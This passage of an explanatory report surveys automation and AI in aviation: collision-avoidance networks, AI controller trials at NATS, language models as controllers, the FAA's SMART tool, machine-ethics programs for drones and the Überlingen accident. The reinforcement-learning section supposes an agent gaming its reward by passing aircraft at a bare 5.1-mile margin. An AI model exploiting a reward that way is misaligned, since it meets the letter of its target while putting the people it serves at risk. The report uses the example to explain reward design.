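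In millions of simulated encounters, the network did better than its source table on most of the measures of safety and efficiency that Julian and colleagues used, and slightly worse on one measure of efficiency. It did so even though it differed from the table in up to a tenth of turning cases. These differences are not necessarily errors, because the table is itself an approximation with gaps between its grid points, which the network smooths over.

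Averages over millions of encounters can hide a rare bad advisory. Engineers can compare the network with the table at all 120 million grid points, but the table has no entries between those points. This is one reason researchers use these networks as a standard test case for formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check software.

### What controllers use today

Separation is harder to reduce to a table, because a controller may have to manage twenty aircraft at once and follow agreements about the height at which each will enter the next sector (the block of airspace that one controller handles).

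Controllers already have software that predicts conflicts. Procter and Rouncefield (2025, *Trustworthy AI*) observed controllers in two UK operations rooms and talked with 12 of them. One said that at least half of the potential conflicts one tool showed "were never conflicts", and that controllers had to get good at weeding them out. Another considered 90% of a tool's output "spot on". These are personal impressions rather than measured error rates, but they show that false alarms are a practical problem here too.

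The software leaves the solution to the controller. According to *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), no operational system makes controllers' decisions for them, despite more than fifty years of research. They consider ARGOS the closest to doing so. ARGOS, a prototype from the European agency Eurocontrol that is not yet in operation, uses hand-written rules to solve problems.

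### Reinforcement learning for conflict resolution

Many researchers now try reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error in a simulator. The program, called an agent, receives the positions, heights and speeds of the aircraft and issues an instruction, such as a turn. The simulator then advances the flights and gives the agent a reward or a penalty. Over many thousands of simulated flights, the agent becomes more likely to issue the instructions that led to higher rewards.

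The underlying model is often the same Markov decision process that ACAS X uses, but the computer solves it differently. If each of twenty aircraft could be in only 100 states, there would be 10⁴⁰ combinations, too many to store in a table. A learning agent tries a tiny fraction of them and has to generalise to the rest, so it may behave badly in a situation unlike any in its training.

The reward also has to reflect good controlling. Suppose the designers subtract 1,000 points for each loss of separation, 1 point for each instruction and 1 point for each extra mile flown. An agent could then score very well by letting two aircraft pass 5.1 miles apart. This saves an instruction and some fuel and breaks no rule, but a slightly stronger wind would have brought the aircraft too close. Designers can vary the wind in training or add a penalty for narrow margins, but they first have to know what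 a good controller would object to.

Carvell and colleagues argue that academic researchers have often simplified the controller's job to suit the technology, and so have measured the wrong thing. They propose giving machines the same practical tests that trainee controllers take.

### Project Bluebird's test of two AI controllers

Carvell works for NATS, the UK's leading provider of air traffic control, which runs Project Bluebird with the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. According to *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), the project's main aim is to provide a place to train and test AI agents for air traffic control. Its researchers built a digital twin, a detailed computer simulation of real airspace. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes it as the first probabilistic twin of operational en route airspace, covering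 the area controlled from the London Area Control Centre.

For the tests, the twin also had to reproduce exercises from NATS's training college. The team took 46 recorded runs by human trainees, entered the same instructions into the twin and compared the resulting flight paths with the recorded ones. The average error was about a quarter of a nautical mile or less horizontally and under 40 feet vertically. In the worst of the three exercises, about 8% of aircraft strayed beyond the limits instructors had suggested, 2.5 nautical miles horizontally or 500 feet vertically. The team checked these cases by hand to make sure the deviations did not create or remove a conflict. The comparison shows that the twin matches the college simulator well, but it does not test the twin against real flights.

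The college's basic course for en route controllers lasts five months and includes about 30 practice exercises in a fictional sector called Medway. In 15 workshops with controllers and instructors, the researchers adapted the course into Machine Basic Training. It grades safety, controlling, planning and coordination (handing aircraft to the next sector as agreed). It leaves out radio communication and human factors, which human trainees also have to master.

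Each agent controlled traffic in three 30-minute exercises that its developers had not seen. An instructor watched each exercise and wrote a report on it, with grades on a four-point scale. A certified assessor then considered all three reports and judged each of four skills satisfactory or unsatisfactory. An agent must be satisfactory in all four skills to pass the course.

The two agents were both prototypes, and neither was a learned system. Hawk follows rules that the team drew from interviews with experts and from training materials. Falcon plans a path for every aircraft and repeatedly adjusts the plans, keeping changes that improve them. The table shows which skills the assessor judged good enough:

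| Agent and date of test | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hawk, January 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| Hawk, August 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Falcon failed on safety although no aircraft lost separation in any of its exercises. Hawk also kept the aircraft apart, but the assessor noted one unsafe clearance and six failures to "ensure" separation. NATS teaches trainees to give instructions that will keep aircraft safe even if the controller says nothing more. For example, if one aircraft has to climb through the level of another, a careful controller first stops the climb 1,000 feet below the other aircraft. An agent might calculate that the aircraft will get through in time and clear it all the way up. Only the second plan can become dangerous if the aircraft climbs more slowly than predicted or the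 radio fails. A reward based only on avoiding losses of separation would give an agent no incentive to choose the first plan.

Detailed reports also helped the developers. In January, Hawk let some aircraft leave the sector at the wrong height. The team changed Hawk's rules so that it found conflicts earlier and positioned aircraft in advance, and by August every aircraft left at the agreed height.

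The grades depend on judgement, so the researchers checked how closely instructors agreed. At least seven instructors graded each of 19 runs, some by human trainees and some by agents. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. That is reasonable but far from perfect, and the instructors agreed as closely on the agents as on the trainees. Each agent's result rests on only 90 minutes of controlling in a simplified sector. NATS helped to develop the agents and also ran the assessment, but favouritism seems unlikely because it failed its own agents on safety.

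Carvell and colleagues plan to turn the instructors' comments into reward functions, which would give learning agents a better target. According to *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026), another agent from the project will take a version of the same course and will also be graded on how understandable its decisions are.

### Language models as controllers

Controllers work mostly by speaking, so researchers have also tried large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models in realistic exchanges with pilots, using five ways of writing the instructions. The best result was 0.31 on ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 for how much of a model's wording matches a human controller's in the same order.

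A model could score badly for a safe instruction phrased in different words, and it could score well for a dangerous one. For example, "Speedbird 123 climb flight level 350" shares five of its six words with "Speedbird 123 climb flight level 330" and so scores 0.83, but the two heights are 2,000 feet apart. Nobody can work out from these scores how often aircraft would have lost separation.

In the same study, showing the models a sample transcript made eight of the nine sound more like the human controller but did not raise their scores from an automated judge. The researchers concluded that the models had learned the style of controller speech but not the decisions behind it. All nine did better when given the real conversation so far than when building on their own earlier replies, which suggests that errors accumulate during an exchange. The largest open model did worst overall, so size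 alone didn't help.

The researchers advise keeping current language models out of the control loop. They think the models could be useful for drafting routine messages, supporting training simulators and screening recorded conversations, where a person can catch a mistake before it reaches an aircraft.

### SMART and the flow of traffic

On 21 September 2026, the FAA began using SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories), an AI-supported planning tool, for flights at the three main airports around Washington. According to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*, the FAA wants the tool to reduce delays and cancellations, not to improve safety.

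SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and the number of controllers on duty. It forecasts where there will be more flights than an airport or a block of airspace can handle, and recommends different routes or departure times. It uses machine learning to make predictions and does not generate text as a chatbot does, as Davis explains in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?*

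Suppose a sector can handle 40 flights an hour and 46 plan to cross it between five and six o'clock. Flow managers have to delay or reroute six of them. If a storm is likely to halve the sector's capacity, that number rises to 26, and it helps to know before those flights take off. Deciding whose flights to delay also raises a question of fairness between airlines.

*FAA expands SMART air traffic tool to all 22 US en route* (Pope, 2026) describes how FAA specialists in Washington review the data and send recommendations to the agency's command centre in Warrenton, Virginia. The command centre forwards them to the facilities that handle the airspace, where local managers decide whether to act on them. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. This would make SMART a Level 1 system in EASA's terms.

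The software comes from Air Space Intelligence, a Boston company that already sells a similar tool to airline dispatchers. Its 12-year contract is worth about $875 million and also covers a new data platform for the command centre, according to ExecutiveGov's *FAA Launches AI-Supported SMART Airspace Planning Tool*.

### Objections to SMART

The airlines' trade association praised SMART, but the controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, neither supported nor opposed its launch. The union said it had "not been involved in the design, testing, or implementation of SMART" and so could not say how the tool would affect controllers, WBOI reported in *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026). Dave Riley, a retired controller, told WBOI that he wasn't worried about safety, since people would still separate the aircraft, but he doubted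 that SMART would do much about the controller shortage.

Don Beyer, a member of Congress whose district includes Reagan National Airport, objected more strongly, saying the FAA should not use his constituents "as guinea pigs for an unproven AI air traffic control system". Phillip Buckendorf, the head of Air Space Intelligence, replied in an interview for KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* that SMART does not control traffic and that "the machine never makes a decision".

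Buckendorf is right that SMART cannot put two aircraft on a collision course by itself. But if SMART underestimates a storm and everyone accepts its forecast, too many aircraft may reach the same sector, and the controller there will have more conflicts to resolve. Human review helps only if reviewers notice such mistakes, which depends on their training and on how well the FAA has tested the tool.

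More than two dozen lawmakers asked about both on 9 October. They wanted the FAA to suspend the rollout until it had answered, and they requested details of a planned 90-day evaluation. On 10 November, 50 days after the launch, the FAA announced that it was extending SMART to all 22 of its en route control centres. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, notes that the FAA did not address their questions about testing and training in the announcement. Davis reports that officials have said phased testing, staff training and assessments came before the expansion, but a statement that tests took place is much weaker evidence than the test results would be.

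According to early FAA figures, SMART had helped reroute 180 flights, or fewer than four a day, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel on each. Judging the benefit also requires knowing how many of those flights managers would have rerouted without SMART, and whether the rerouting delayed other flights.

Three days after the announcement, on 13 November, the FAA halted departures across the United States for about four hours. Some people suspected SMART because of the timing. Air Space Intelligence denied any connection, as Texas Public Radio reported in *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026). The transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, also denied it. In *Transportation Secretary Unable to Explain Why Air Traffic Control Systems Were Updated*, Tangermann (2026) called Duffy's account vague and asked why technicians had worked on the network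 on a busy Friday afternoon.

Investigators looked at the communications network instead. A flood of data had made older equipment unstable and disrupted radio and radar at 17 of the 22 centres, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. On 1 December the head of the FAA told Congress that a new router installed on a flawed fibre-optic line had caused the disruption, as Scripps News reported in *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic* (2026). None of this suggests that SMART was at fault, but it supports the critics who said that better planning software would not fix the FAA's ageing equipment.

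### Which systems are in operation?

In live traffic, TCAS II instructs crews using rules that engineers wrote, while SMART uses machine learning but only advises. The machine-learning systems that would instruct aircraft are still in simulation.

| System | What it does | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TCAS II | Tells crews to climb, descend or level off | In operation on airliners |
| ACAS X for airliners | Does the same, using a table computed in advance | Designed to succeed TCAS II, which is still the standard equipment |
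| ACAS Xu | Also advises turns, for uncrewed aircraft | Flight-tested in 2014 |
| ACAS Xu neural networks | Replace the table of turning advisories | Tested in simulation |
| Conflict-detection tools | Warn controllers of possible conflicts | In operation |
| Reinforcement learning agents | Choose instructions to resolve conflicts | Simulation only |
| Hawk and Falcon | Control all the traffic in a sector | Simulation only |
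| Language models | Produce a controller's radio messages | Simulation only |
| SMART | Recommends routes and departure times | In operation, with people deciding |

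## Which of these decisions are ethical, and can the ethics be written down?

A computer that checks whether a runway is long enough faces no moral question, because the answer doesn't favour anyone. A decision becomes ethical when helping or protecting some people leaves others worse off. In flight operations this happens in three main ways:

- *Who bears a risk.* A pilot without engine power may have to choose between a landing place that is better for the people on board and one that is safer for people below.
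- *Who gets priority.* Two damaged aircraft may need the same runway, or a storm may force flow managers to delay some airlines' flights and not others'.
- *How much safety is worth how much cost.* Extra margins use up fuel, time and airspace, and someone has to decide when to stop adding them.

The law already answers some of these questions. Designers answer others when they set numbers such as the weight given to hospitals in a diversion aid or the penalty for issuing an alert in ACAS X, though they usually don't call these moral choices. Whoever is in charge at the time decides the rest.

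### What the law settles and what it leaves open

Pilots in the United States must protect the people below them on every flight. Section 91.119 of the federal aviation regulations (*Minimum safe altitudes* in the eCFR) requires them to fly high enough to make an emergency landing "without undue hazard to persons or property on the surface" if an engine fails. Over a town or a crowd, they must also stay at least 1,000 feet above the highest obstacle within 2,000 feet. Elsewhere, the minimum is usually 500 feet above the ground.

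The fixed minimum altitude and the emergency landing requirement apply separately. Suppose a light aircraft glides 9 feet forward for each foot of height it loses, and the nearest open ground is 3 nautical miles away across a city. From 1,000 feet the aircraft can glide only about 1.5 nautical miles, so it meets the fixed minimum but probably not the emergency landing requirement. From 3,000 feet it can glide about 4.4 nautical miles. The pilot is therefore legally required to climb and burn more fuel to protect people on the ground, a choice settled before the flight.

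A computer could easily check the fixed heights. "Undue" is harder to check, because the regulation gives no number of people or level of risk. The rule also makes an exception for take-off and landing, when aircraft have to fly low, often over cities.

The law also leaves some questions of priority open. US right-of-way rules put an aircraft in distress ahead of other traffic, but they don't rank two aircraft that are both in distress. Suppose an airliner carrying 180 people and a small aircraft carrying six, with smoke in its cabin, are both in distress when they reach an airport with one runway. One of them has to circle for six minutes. Waiting would raise the risk of a crash by half a percentage point for the airliner and by 15 percentage points for the small aircraft.

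A common way to compare the options is by expected deaths, the number of people who could die multiplied by the probability that they will. If a crash would kill everyone on board, making either aircraft wait adds 0.9 expected deaths, so this comparison doesn't favor either one. But each person in the small aircraft would bear 30 times as much extra risk as each person in the airliner, which is a reason to let the small aircraft land first that a program would not take into account if it only added up deaths.

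### A forced landing with two possible sites

In another invented case, an aircraft with ten people on board has lost all engine power and can glide to a rough pasture or a smooth beach. Landing in the pasture is dangerous for the people on board, but only two farm workers are nearby. The beach is much better for landing, but 40 people are on it.

| | Pasture | Beach |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of death for each person on board | 30% | 5% |
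| Chance of death for each person on the ground | 5% | 5% |
| Expected deaths on board | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Expected deaths on the ground | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Total | 3.1 | **2.5** |

If every death counts equally, the aircraft should land on the beach. Landing there shifts much of the danger from the passengers, who chose to fly and benefit from flying, to people who have nothing to do with the flight. One might therefore hold that the deaths of people on the beach should count for more.

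A designer can write this view down by multiplying deaths on the ground by a weight, w. The total is then 3.0 + 0.1w for the pasture and 0.5 + 2.0w for the beach.

| Weight on each death on the ground | Pasture | Beach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.10 | **2.50** |
| 1.5 | **3.15** | 3.50 |
| 2 | **3.20** | 4.50 |

Someone who counts a bystander's death and a passenger's death equally will send the aircraft to the beach. The choice switches to the pasture when the bystander's death is given about 1.3 times the weight of the passenger's. Two people can therefore agree about every probability and still disagree about where to land, and no flight test would show which of them is right.

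The argument from consent has weaknesses. Passengers accept a small risk of an accident, but they probably do not also agree to a worse landing place to spare others. A child on board may not have chosen to fly at all. One could also compare the landing places by the greatest risk that any one person faces, instead of adding up deaths. This would favour the beach, where nobody would face more than a 5% risk, over the pasture, where everyone on board would face a 30% risk.

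A strict rule to endanger as few bystanders as possible would send the aircraft to the pasture, even if landing there were likely to kill eight of the ten people on board.

The choice is much easier when nobody is on board. The expected deaths are 0.1 at the pasture and 2.0 at the beach, so a system that gives any positive weight to deaths on the ground will choose the pasture. This makes uncrewed aircraft a natural place to start writing ethics into software.

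### Ethical principles in an uncrewed aircraft

*Formal Verification of Ethical Choices in Autonomous Systems*, a 2016 article by Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher, Marija Slavkovik and Matt Webster, describes a program for an uncrewed aircraft that ranks ethical principles instead of counting deaths. The researchers formally verify that the program follows this ranking. An earlier paper by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, describes a prototype called Ethan.

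Ethan normally uses plans that engineers have checked against the rules of the air. If none applies, or one has failed, it requests new plans from a separate planning program. The planner labels each new plan with the principles it might violate. Ethan then compares the plans by their most serious violations, and considers lesser ones only to break a tie.

The general ranking puts harm to people as the worst violation, followed by harm to animals, damage to the aircraft itself and damage to other property. The designers turn this into a more specific list for each phase of flight. In one scenario the aircraft is low on fuel and has no safe place to land, and the planner finds three options. A higher number means a more serious violation:

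| Landing site | Principles at risk |
|---|---|
| Field with power lines | Critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), low-flying rule (2), own aircraft (1) |
| Field with people | People (5), low-flying rule (2) |
| Empty public road | Critical infrastructure (4), low-flying rule (2) |

Ethan rules out the field with people because it has the most serious violation. The other two sites tie at 4, but the field with power lines also puts objects on the ground at risk, so Ethan chooses the road.

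In another scenario, a second aircraft approaches head-on. Ethan turns right, as the rules of the air require, but the intruder keeps coming. Ethan then breaks the rule by turning left, and if that also fails, it returns to base. The law gives human pilots broad freedom to break rules for safety, and Ethan's left turn is a narrow version of this freedom that a program can carry out.

### What the proof covers

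The researchers checked the intruder scenario with a model checker, software that works through every state a small system can reach and tests whether a property always holds. In the checks, the intruder could appear or vanish at any point, and each plan could succeed or fail. The property was that whenever Ethan picks a plan that violates a principle, every untried plan violates a principle at least as serious. Each check covered 54 states and took less than half a minute.

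The 2016 article applied the method to an emergency landing with four possible sites, including an empty field. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) explains that the checker tried every combination of available sites and confirmed, for example, that the aircraft would use a public road only if no empty field was available. But checks can become slow. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) reports that verifying four properties of the uncrewed aircraft took four days.

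These proofs are much stronger evidence than a few successful simulations, because they cover every case in the model. But they show only that the program follows its ranking, and they rest on several assumptions.

The proof assumes that the planner's labels are correct. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) says that it concerns plans the agent "knows" to be unethical. If a camera misses the people in a field and the planner labels it empty, Ethan may land on them without violating the proven property. The designers also have to anticipate every type of situation the aircraft will meet and prepare a list of principles for each.

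The ranking must also be correct, and it is easy to get wrong. In a scenario where the brakes fail on a runway, Dennis and colleagues rank hitting a crewed aircraft as the worst outcome and damaging the uncrewed one as the least serious. The code printed in the paper numbers the principles in the opposite order. This is probably a slip, since Ethan turned left towards the runway lights, as intended. But if Ethan had applied the rule in the text to the printed numbers, it would have continued into the crewed aircraft, and a proof that it follows its ranking would still have succeeded.

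Ethan also ignores how badly a plan violates a principle. Suppose the aircraft in the pasture-and-beach example has nobody on board. Both sites endanger people on the ground, so they tie on the most serious principle, even though expected deaths are 20 times higher at the beach. If landing in the pasture might also damage a fence, Ethan selects the beach. The planner could leave out very small risks to people, but someone would have to choose the cut-off, which would determine where the aircraft lands.

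### The house that would not evacuate

Dennis and Fisher argue against relying on the approval of the people affected to prevent a bad ranking. Their example is a program they helped to build for a smart home. It applied the principle of double effect, from Catholic theology, under which an action with a bad side effect can be acceptable only if the bad effect is not the means to the good one.

The designers gave people's safety a value of 10 and switched-on lights a value of −1, because lights use electricity. They then simulated a fire at night, when the people in the house needed light to find their way out. The program refused to evacuate the house because it treated the electricity use as a bad means to a good end.

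Each rule looked sensible on its own, and the program applied all of them correctly. The researchers who built it could not agree at first on how to fix the example. Dennis and Fisher therefore recommend testing both whether the program follows its principles and whether it does the right thing in specific situations where people agree on the answer, such as evacuating a burning house by day or night.

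Other researchers have tried different formal languages. Ghosh and Smith (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, classify actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden and check the model automatically, aiming to support certification. *Formal Raising* (2026) notes that Ghosh and Smith's method also handles changes in the surroundings and that they demonstrated it on an uncrewed aircraft. People still have to decide how to classify each action.

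### The German ruling on hijacked airliners

Weighing deaths against each other assumes that some lives may be traded for others. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected this assumption for hijacked aircraft in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*, which struck down section 14(3) of the Aviation Security Act. That section had allowed the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft that someone intended to use as a weapon against people on the ground.

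Suppose a hijacked airliner has 100 innocent people on board and may be heading for a building with 1,000 people inside. There is a 10% chance that the hijackers will crash into the building and kill all 1,100, and otherwise everyone survives. Shooting the aircraft down kills 100 people, while holding fire leads to 110 expected deaths. A program that only minimised expected deaths would shoot, although nine times out of ten nobody would have died if it had held fire.

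The court would have objected even if the crash had been certain. It held that the state would be using the passengers and crew as mere objects, killing them as a means to save others, and that this violated their human dignity. It also answered several arguments in favour of the law:

- *The passengers accepted the risk when they boarded.* The court called this "an entirely preposterous fiction".
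- *They would die soon anyway.* A life has the same protection however short it is likely to be, and in practice nobody can usually be sure that the passengers are doomed.
- *They have become part of the weapon.* This treats the victims as things.
- *The state must protect the people on the ground.* It must, but only by means that the constitution allows.

The court accepted that the state could, in principle, use force against an aircraft with nobody or only the attackers on board. Attackers are responsible for the danger they create and can end it by turning away. The whole provision was still void because the federal parliament had no power to pass it, according to the court's press release, *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006).

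A forced landing differs because a crew that lands on the beach doesn't use anyone there as a means of survival. The landing would go just as well if the beach were empty. People are in danger whichever site the crew picks, and each bystander faces a risk rather than certain death. The ruling therefore doesn't show that comparing expected deaths is wrong in every emergency.

The court objected to a law that approved such killings in advance, but left open how criminal law should judge someone who gave the order to shoot anyway. This matters for software because a program with a fixed weight is more like that law than like a pilot who picks the beach in half a minute during an emergency. The program applies the same policy on every flight, and a government agency may have approved it. The ruling concerns German state power, so it is not a legal ban on landing software, but a designer who relies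 on counting lives needs to justify the choice with more than the total.

### Do trolley cases mislead?

Much of the debate about machines and ethics uses the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Dennis and Fisher point out that small changes to the story greatly alter people's judgements, and that people do not generally agree about what is right in many versions.

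A common objection to cases about whom to sacrifice is that they mislead engineers, because everyone in them knows exactly what will happen and real crews don't. Vereinigung Cockpit, the German pilots' association, told the Constitutional Court that hijackers' motives would generally remain a matter of speculation until the end. A cabin crew union added that the situation on board could change within seconds. Engineers who worry about whom to sacrifice may also neglect improvements to sensors and maintenance that would make the choice less likely to arise.

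The forced landing example supports part of this objection. With equal weights, the beach is the better site if 40 people are on it, but the pasture is better if there are more than 52. A camera count taken from several thousand feet could easily be off by that much. In that case, a more accurate count could do more good than further debate about the value of a bystander's life.

Uncertainty changes the numbers but doesn't remove the moral choice. Suppose the camera can't tell whether 20, 40 or 60 people are on the beach, and each is equally likely. The average is still 40, so the expected deaths are the same as before. The choice still switches at a weight of about 1.3, and someone still has to pick the weight.

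Software also applies the same decision on every flight. Nobody on a particular flight would notice a setting that adds a one-in-ten-million chance of a death, but over 40 million flights it would cause about four deaths. The designer can predict roughly how many people will die, but not who. The hijacking example also shows that a rule based on expected deaths can be more disturbing when outcomes are uncertain than in a standard trolley case.

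Trolley cases are a poor basis for acceptance tests, since a regulator can't mark a program's answer as right or wrong when people disagree. They still show what a rule would do. Regulators can test programs on cases where the answer is clear, such as choosing an empty field over a field full of people, and ask designers to justify the weights they use in other cases.

### Sharing delay fairly

Flow managers make moral choices that are less dramatic but far more frequent. When a storm cuts an airport's capacity, each minute of delay they spare one airline may fall on another.

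The traditional way to share a runway fairly is first come, first served. *A Hybrid Tabu Scatter Search Algorithm for Simulation-Based Optimization* (2025) treats this order as the agreed standard of fairness and counts how many places each aircraft has moved from it. But keeping to the order can waste capacity. Grouping aircraft of similar size avoids some of the extra gaps behind heavy jets and may allow more landings an hour.

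One formal measure of how evenly a plan spreads delay is the Gini index, which economists use for incomes. It takes the difference between every pair of delays and compares the average difference with the average delay:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |dᵢ − dⱼ| / (2n² × d̄)

Here dᵢ and dⱼ are the delays of airlines i and j, n is the number of airlines and d̄ is the average delay. The index is 0 if all airlines have the same delay and is close to 1 if one airline out of many has all the delay.

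Suppose four airlines share the delay caused by a storm. Under one plan, each waits 10 minutes, so the total is 40 minutes and the index is 0. Under another, three airlines have no delay and the fourth waits 30 minutes. The total falls to 30 minutes, but the index rises to 0.75, the highest possible value for four airlines. A program that only minimises total delay would pick the second plan.

*Game-theoretic Regulated Decentralized Coordination for Airspace Sector Overload Mitigation* (2025) found a similar trade-off in simulated traffic. The researchers first assigned departure times to relieve overloaded sectors, then adjusted them to reduce delay without adding to any overload. This lowered the average delay but raised the Gini index from about 0.58 to about 0.75. First come, first served, which many people in aviation regard as fair, scored about 0.71, which is also quite unequal by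 this measure. The index compared sectors, so it doesn't show whether any one airline lost out.

The Gini index also gives a perfect score to a plan that delays everyone by two hours, so a manager has to look at the total delay too. It leaves open whether an airline with 50 flights should bear more delay than an airline with one. Traffic engineers face the same problem on motorways, where *C-EQ-ALINEA* (2026) compares waiting times at entry ramps by the average, the Gini index, the longest delay and the delay in proportion to demand.

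Another approach is to let airlines pay to reduce the delay of particular flights, as Vazirani (2011) proposes in *A Market for Air Traffic Flow Management*. He says the question of fairness is then "simply finessed away", because whoever pays waits less. An airline could protect a flight full of connecting passengers and save money on one where a delay matters less. But the market replaces one view of fairness with another, since a rich airline could pay for shorter delays that a poor one can't afford.

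*Iterative Negotiation and Oversight* (Im, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) combines trading with supervision. In its simulation, airspace sector managers propose new routes and trade credits until they agree on a route. A central authority influences the bargaining through a charge similar to a tax. If the agreement would make a manager spend more credits than it has, the authority adjusts its guidance and the managers try again. The authority still has to decide what it wants the system to achieve.

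Aviation professionals seem fairly comfortable with AI making some of these decisions. In an EASA survey, 231 of them rated eight imagined uses of AI for comfort, trust and acceptance. *Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports that the highest average, 4.88 out of 7, went to a system that assigns airlines to airport terminals, even though its results might be biased. Safety was not directly involved, which may explain the score. Respondents still worried about unfair treatment and harm to competition, and 80% wanted regulation.

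### A tool or a moral agent?

For that survey, EASA deliberately treated AI as a tool and asked how AI would affect people and what they thought of it. Berlenga writes that the focus was "not the ethics of the AI itself as an artificial moral agent". On this view, engineers and managers make the moral choices that the software carries out.

Researchers in machine ethics want some systems to do more. *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong*, by Dennis and Slavkovik, describes the field's aim as enabling autonomous systems to uphold the ethical, legal and social norms of their surroundings. The proposals are more modest than the title, which suggests a machine with a conscience.

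Dennis and Fisher use a classification by the philosopher James Moor. An *implicitly ethical* system behaves acceptably because of how its designers built it, and does not compare right and wrong. TCAS II and Garmin Autoland fit this definition. An *explicitly ethical* system, such as Ethan, compares actions against moral principles while operating. A *full moral agent* can decide for itself what counts as right and wrong, as people do. Most experts think no existing computer system can do this in any meaningful sense.

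Ethan selects plans but can't change its principles, so people remain responsible for those principles. Dennis and Fisher say that developers or deployers must ensure that such a system's reasoning is ethical. EASA could therefore regard Ethan as a tool. The practical disagreement is about whether a machine should compare moral principles during a flight or only follow limits that people worked out beforehand.

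Designers can't foresee every emergency, which is the best argument for having a system compare principles in flight. A fixed rule to turn right fails if the other aircraft turns the same way, but with Ethan's ranking the system can try another option. However, fixed limits are easier to test, and a crew may expect too much of a system described as ethical. The FAA's warning against personifying AI applies here, since a pilot might expect the system to detect a moral problem that its designers never included.

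With a pilot on board, the machine can often just present the options and leave the choice to the pilot. That is harder with Level 3 AI. A cargo aircraft might lose both its engine and its radio link, leaving nobody to choose between the pasture and the beach. Its software would then need some way to rank the two, whether or not its designers called that ethics.

A machine can pass the choice to a person when there is time. *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno et al., 2025) describes search-and-rescue drones that use a language model to list the ethical, legal and safety concerns a plan raises. If a search would take a drone into prohibited airspace, for instance, the system asks a person to approve the flight. But the language model can be unreliable even on simple questions. When the researchers asked it twice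 whether a damaged blue bicycle was relevant to the search for a cyclist with a red one, it answered yes once and no once. A system like this might therefore fail to list a concern, and the person would not know there was a decision to make.

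## Who should prevail when the crew and the machine disagree?

Passing a difficult choice to a person helps only if there is time to ask. In several accidents, crews and automatic systems worked against each other with seconds or minutes left. Those systems all followed rules that engineers wrote, but a learned system would raise the same question about whose command should take effect.

### Überlingen: two opposite instructions

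On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were flying at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany, on crossing paths. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the German accident investigator's account, gives the last minute second by second:

| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
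| 43 | The controller instructs the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS issues "climb" in the Tupolev, which is already starting down, and "descend" in the Boeing |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS instructs the Boeing to descend faster |
| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster |

In the Tupolev, a co-pilot with no duties on that flight pointed out the instruction to climb. The pilot in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The descent continued, and all 71 people died.

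The controller didn't know about either resolution advisory. He was working alone at two workstations, and maintenance had disabled a visual warning that would have alerted him about two and a half minutes before the collision. The Boeing's crew announced their descent by radio, but another aircraft called at the same time and he missed their report.

The aircraft collided because the Boeing's crew followed TCAS while the Tupolev's crew followed the controller. If both crews had followed TCAS, the aircraft would have stayed apart. BFU found that the controller's late instruction would also have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted, because the Boeing would have stayed level and the Tupolev would have passed below it.

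Both crews therefore needed the same rule, and it made sense to put TCAS first because the two units coordinate their advisories, while a controller speaking to one crew may not know what the other crew is doing. But in 2002 the Tupolev's manual gave priority to air traffic control, and ICAO's procedures left pilots free to use their best judgement. The BFU accepted that pilots should in principle have the final decision, but wrote that the pilot "has no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give".

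The BFU recommended that ICAO require crews to follow a resolution advisory even when it contradicts a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. ICAO now gives the advisory priority, according to *Case study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* on Code7700, a website for pilots.

Crews can still break the rule. In June 2011, two aircraft near Bern passed within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of each other. One crew first followed its advisory, then switched to the controller's instructions, according to a summary of the Swiss investigation that Squawk7777 (2013) posted on a pilots' forum.

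### The 737 MAX and a single faulty sensor

Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with larger engines than earlier 737s had, which changed how it handled at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the MAX handle like its predecessors. At high angles of attack, MCAS lowers the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

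On 29 October 2018, one sensor on Lion Air flight 610 gave an angle about 21 degrees too high. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), from the Indonesian accident investigator, describes how MCAS and the pilots then worked against each other:

1. MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down.
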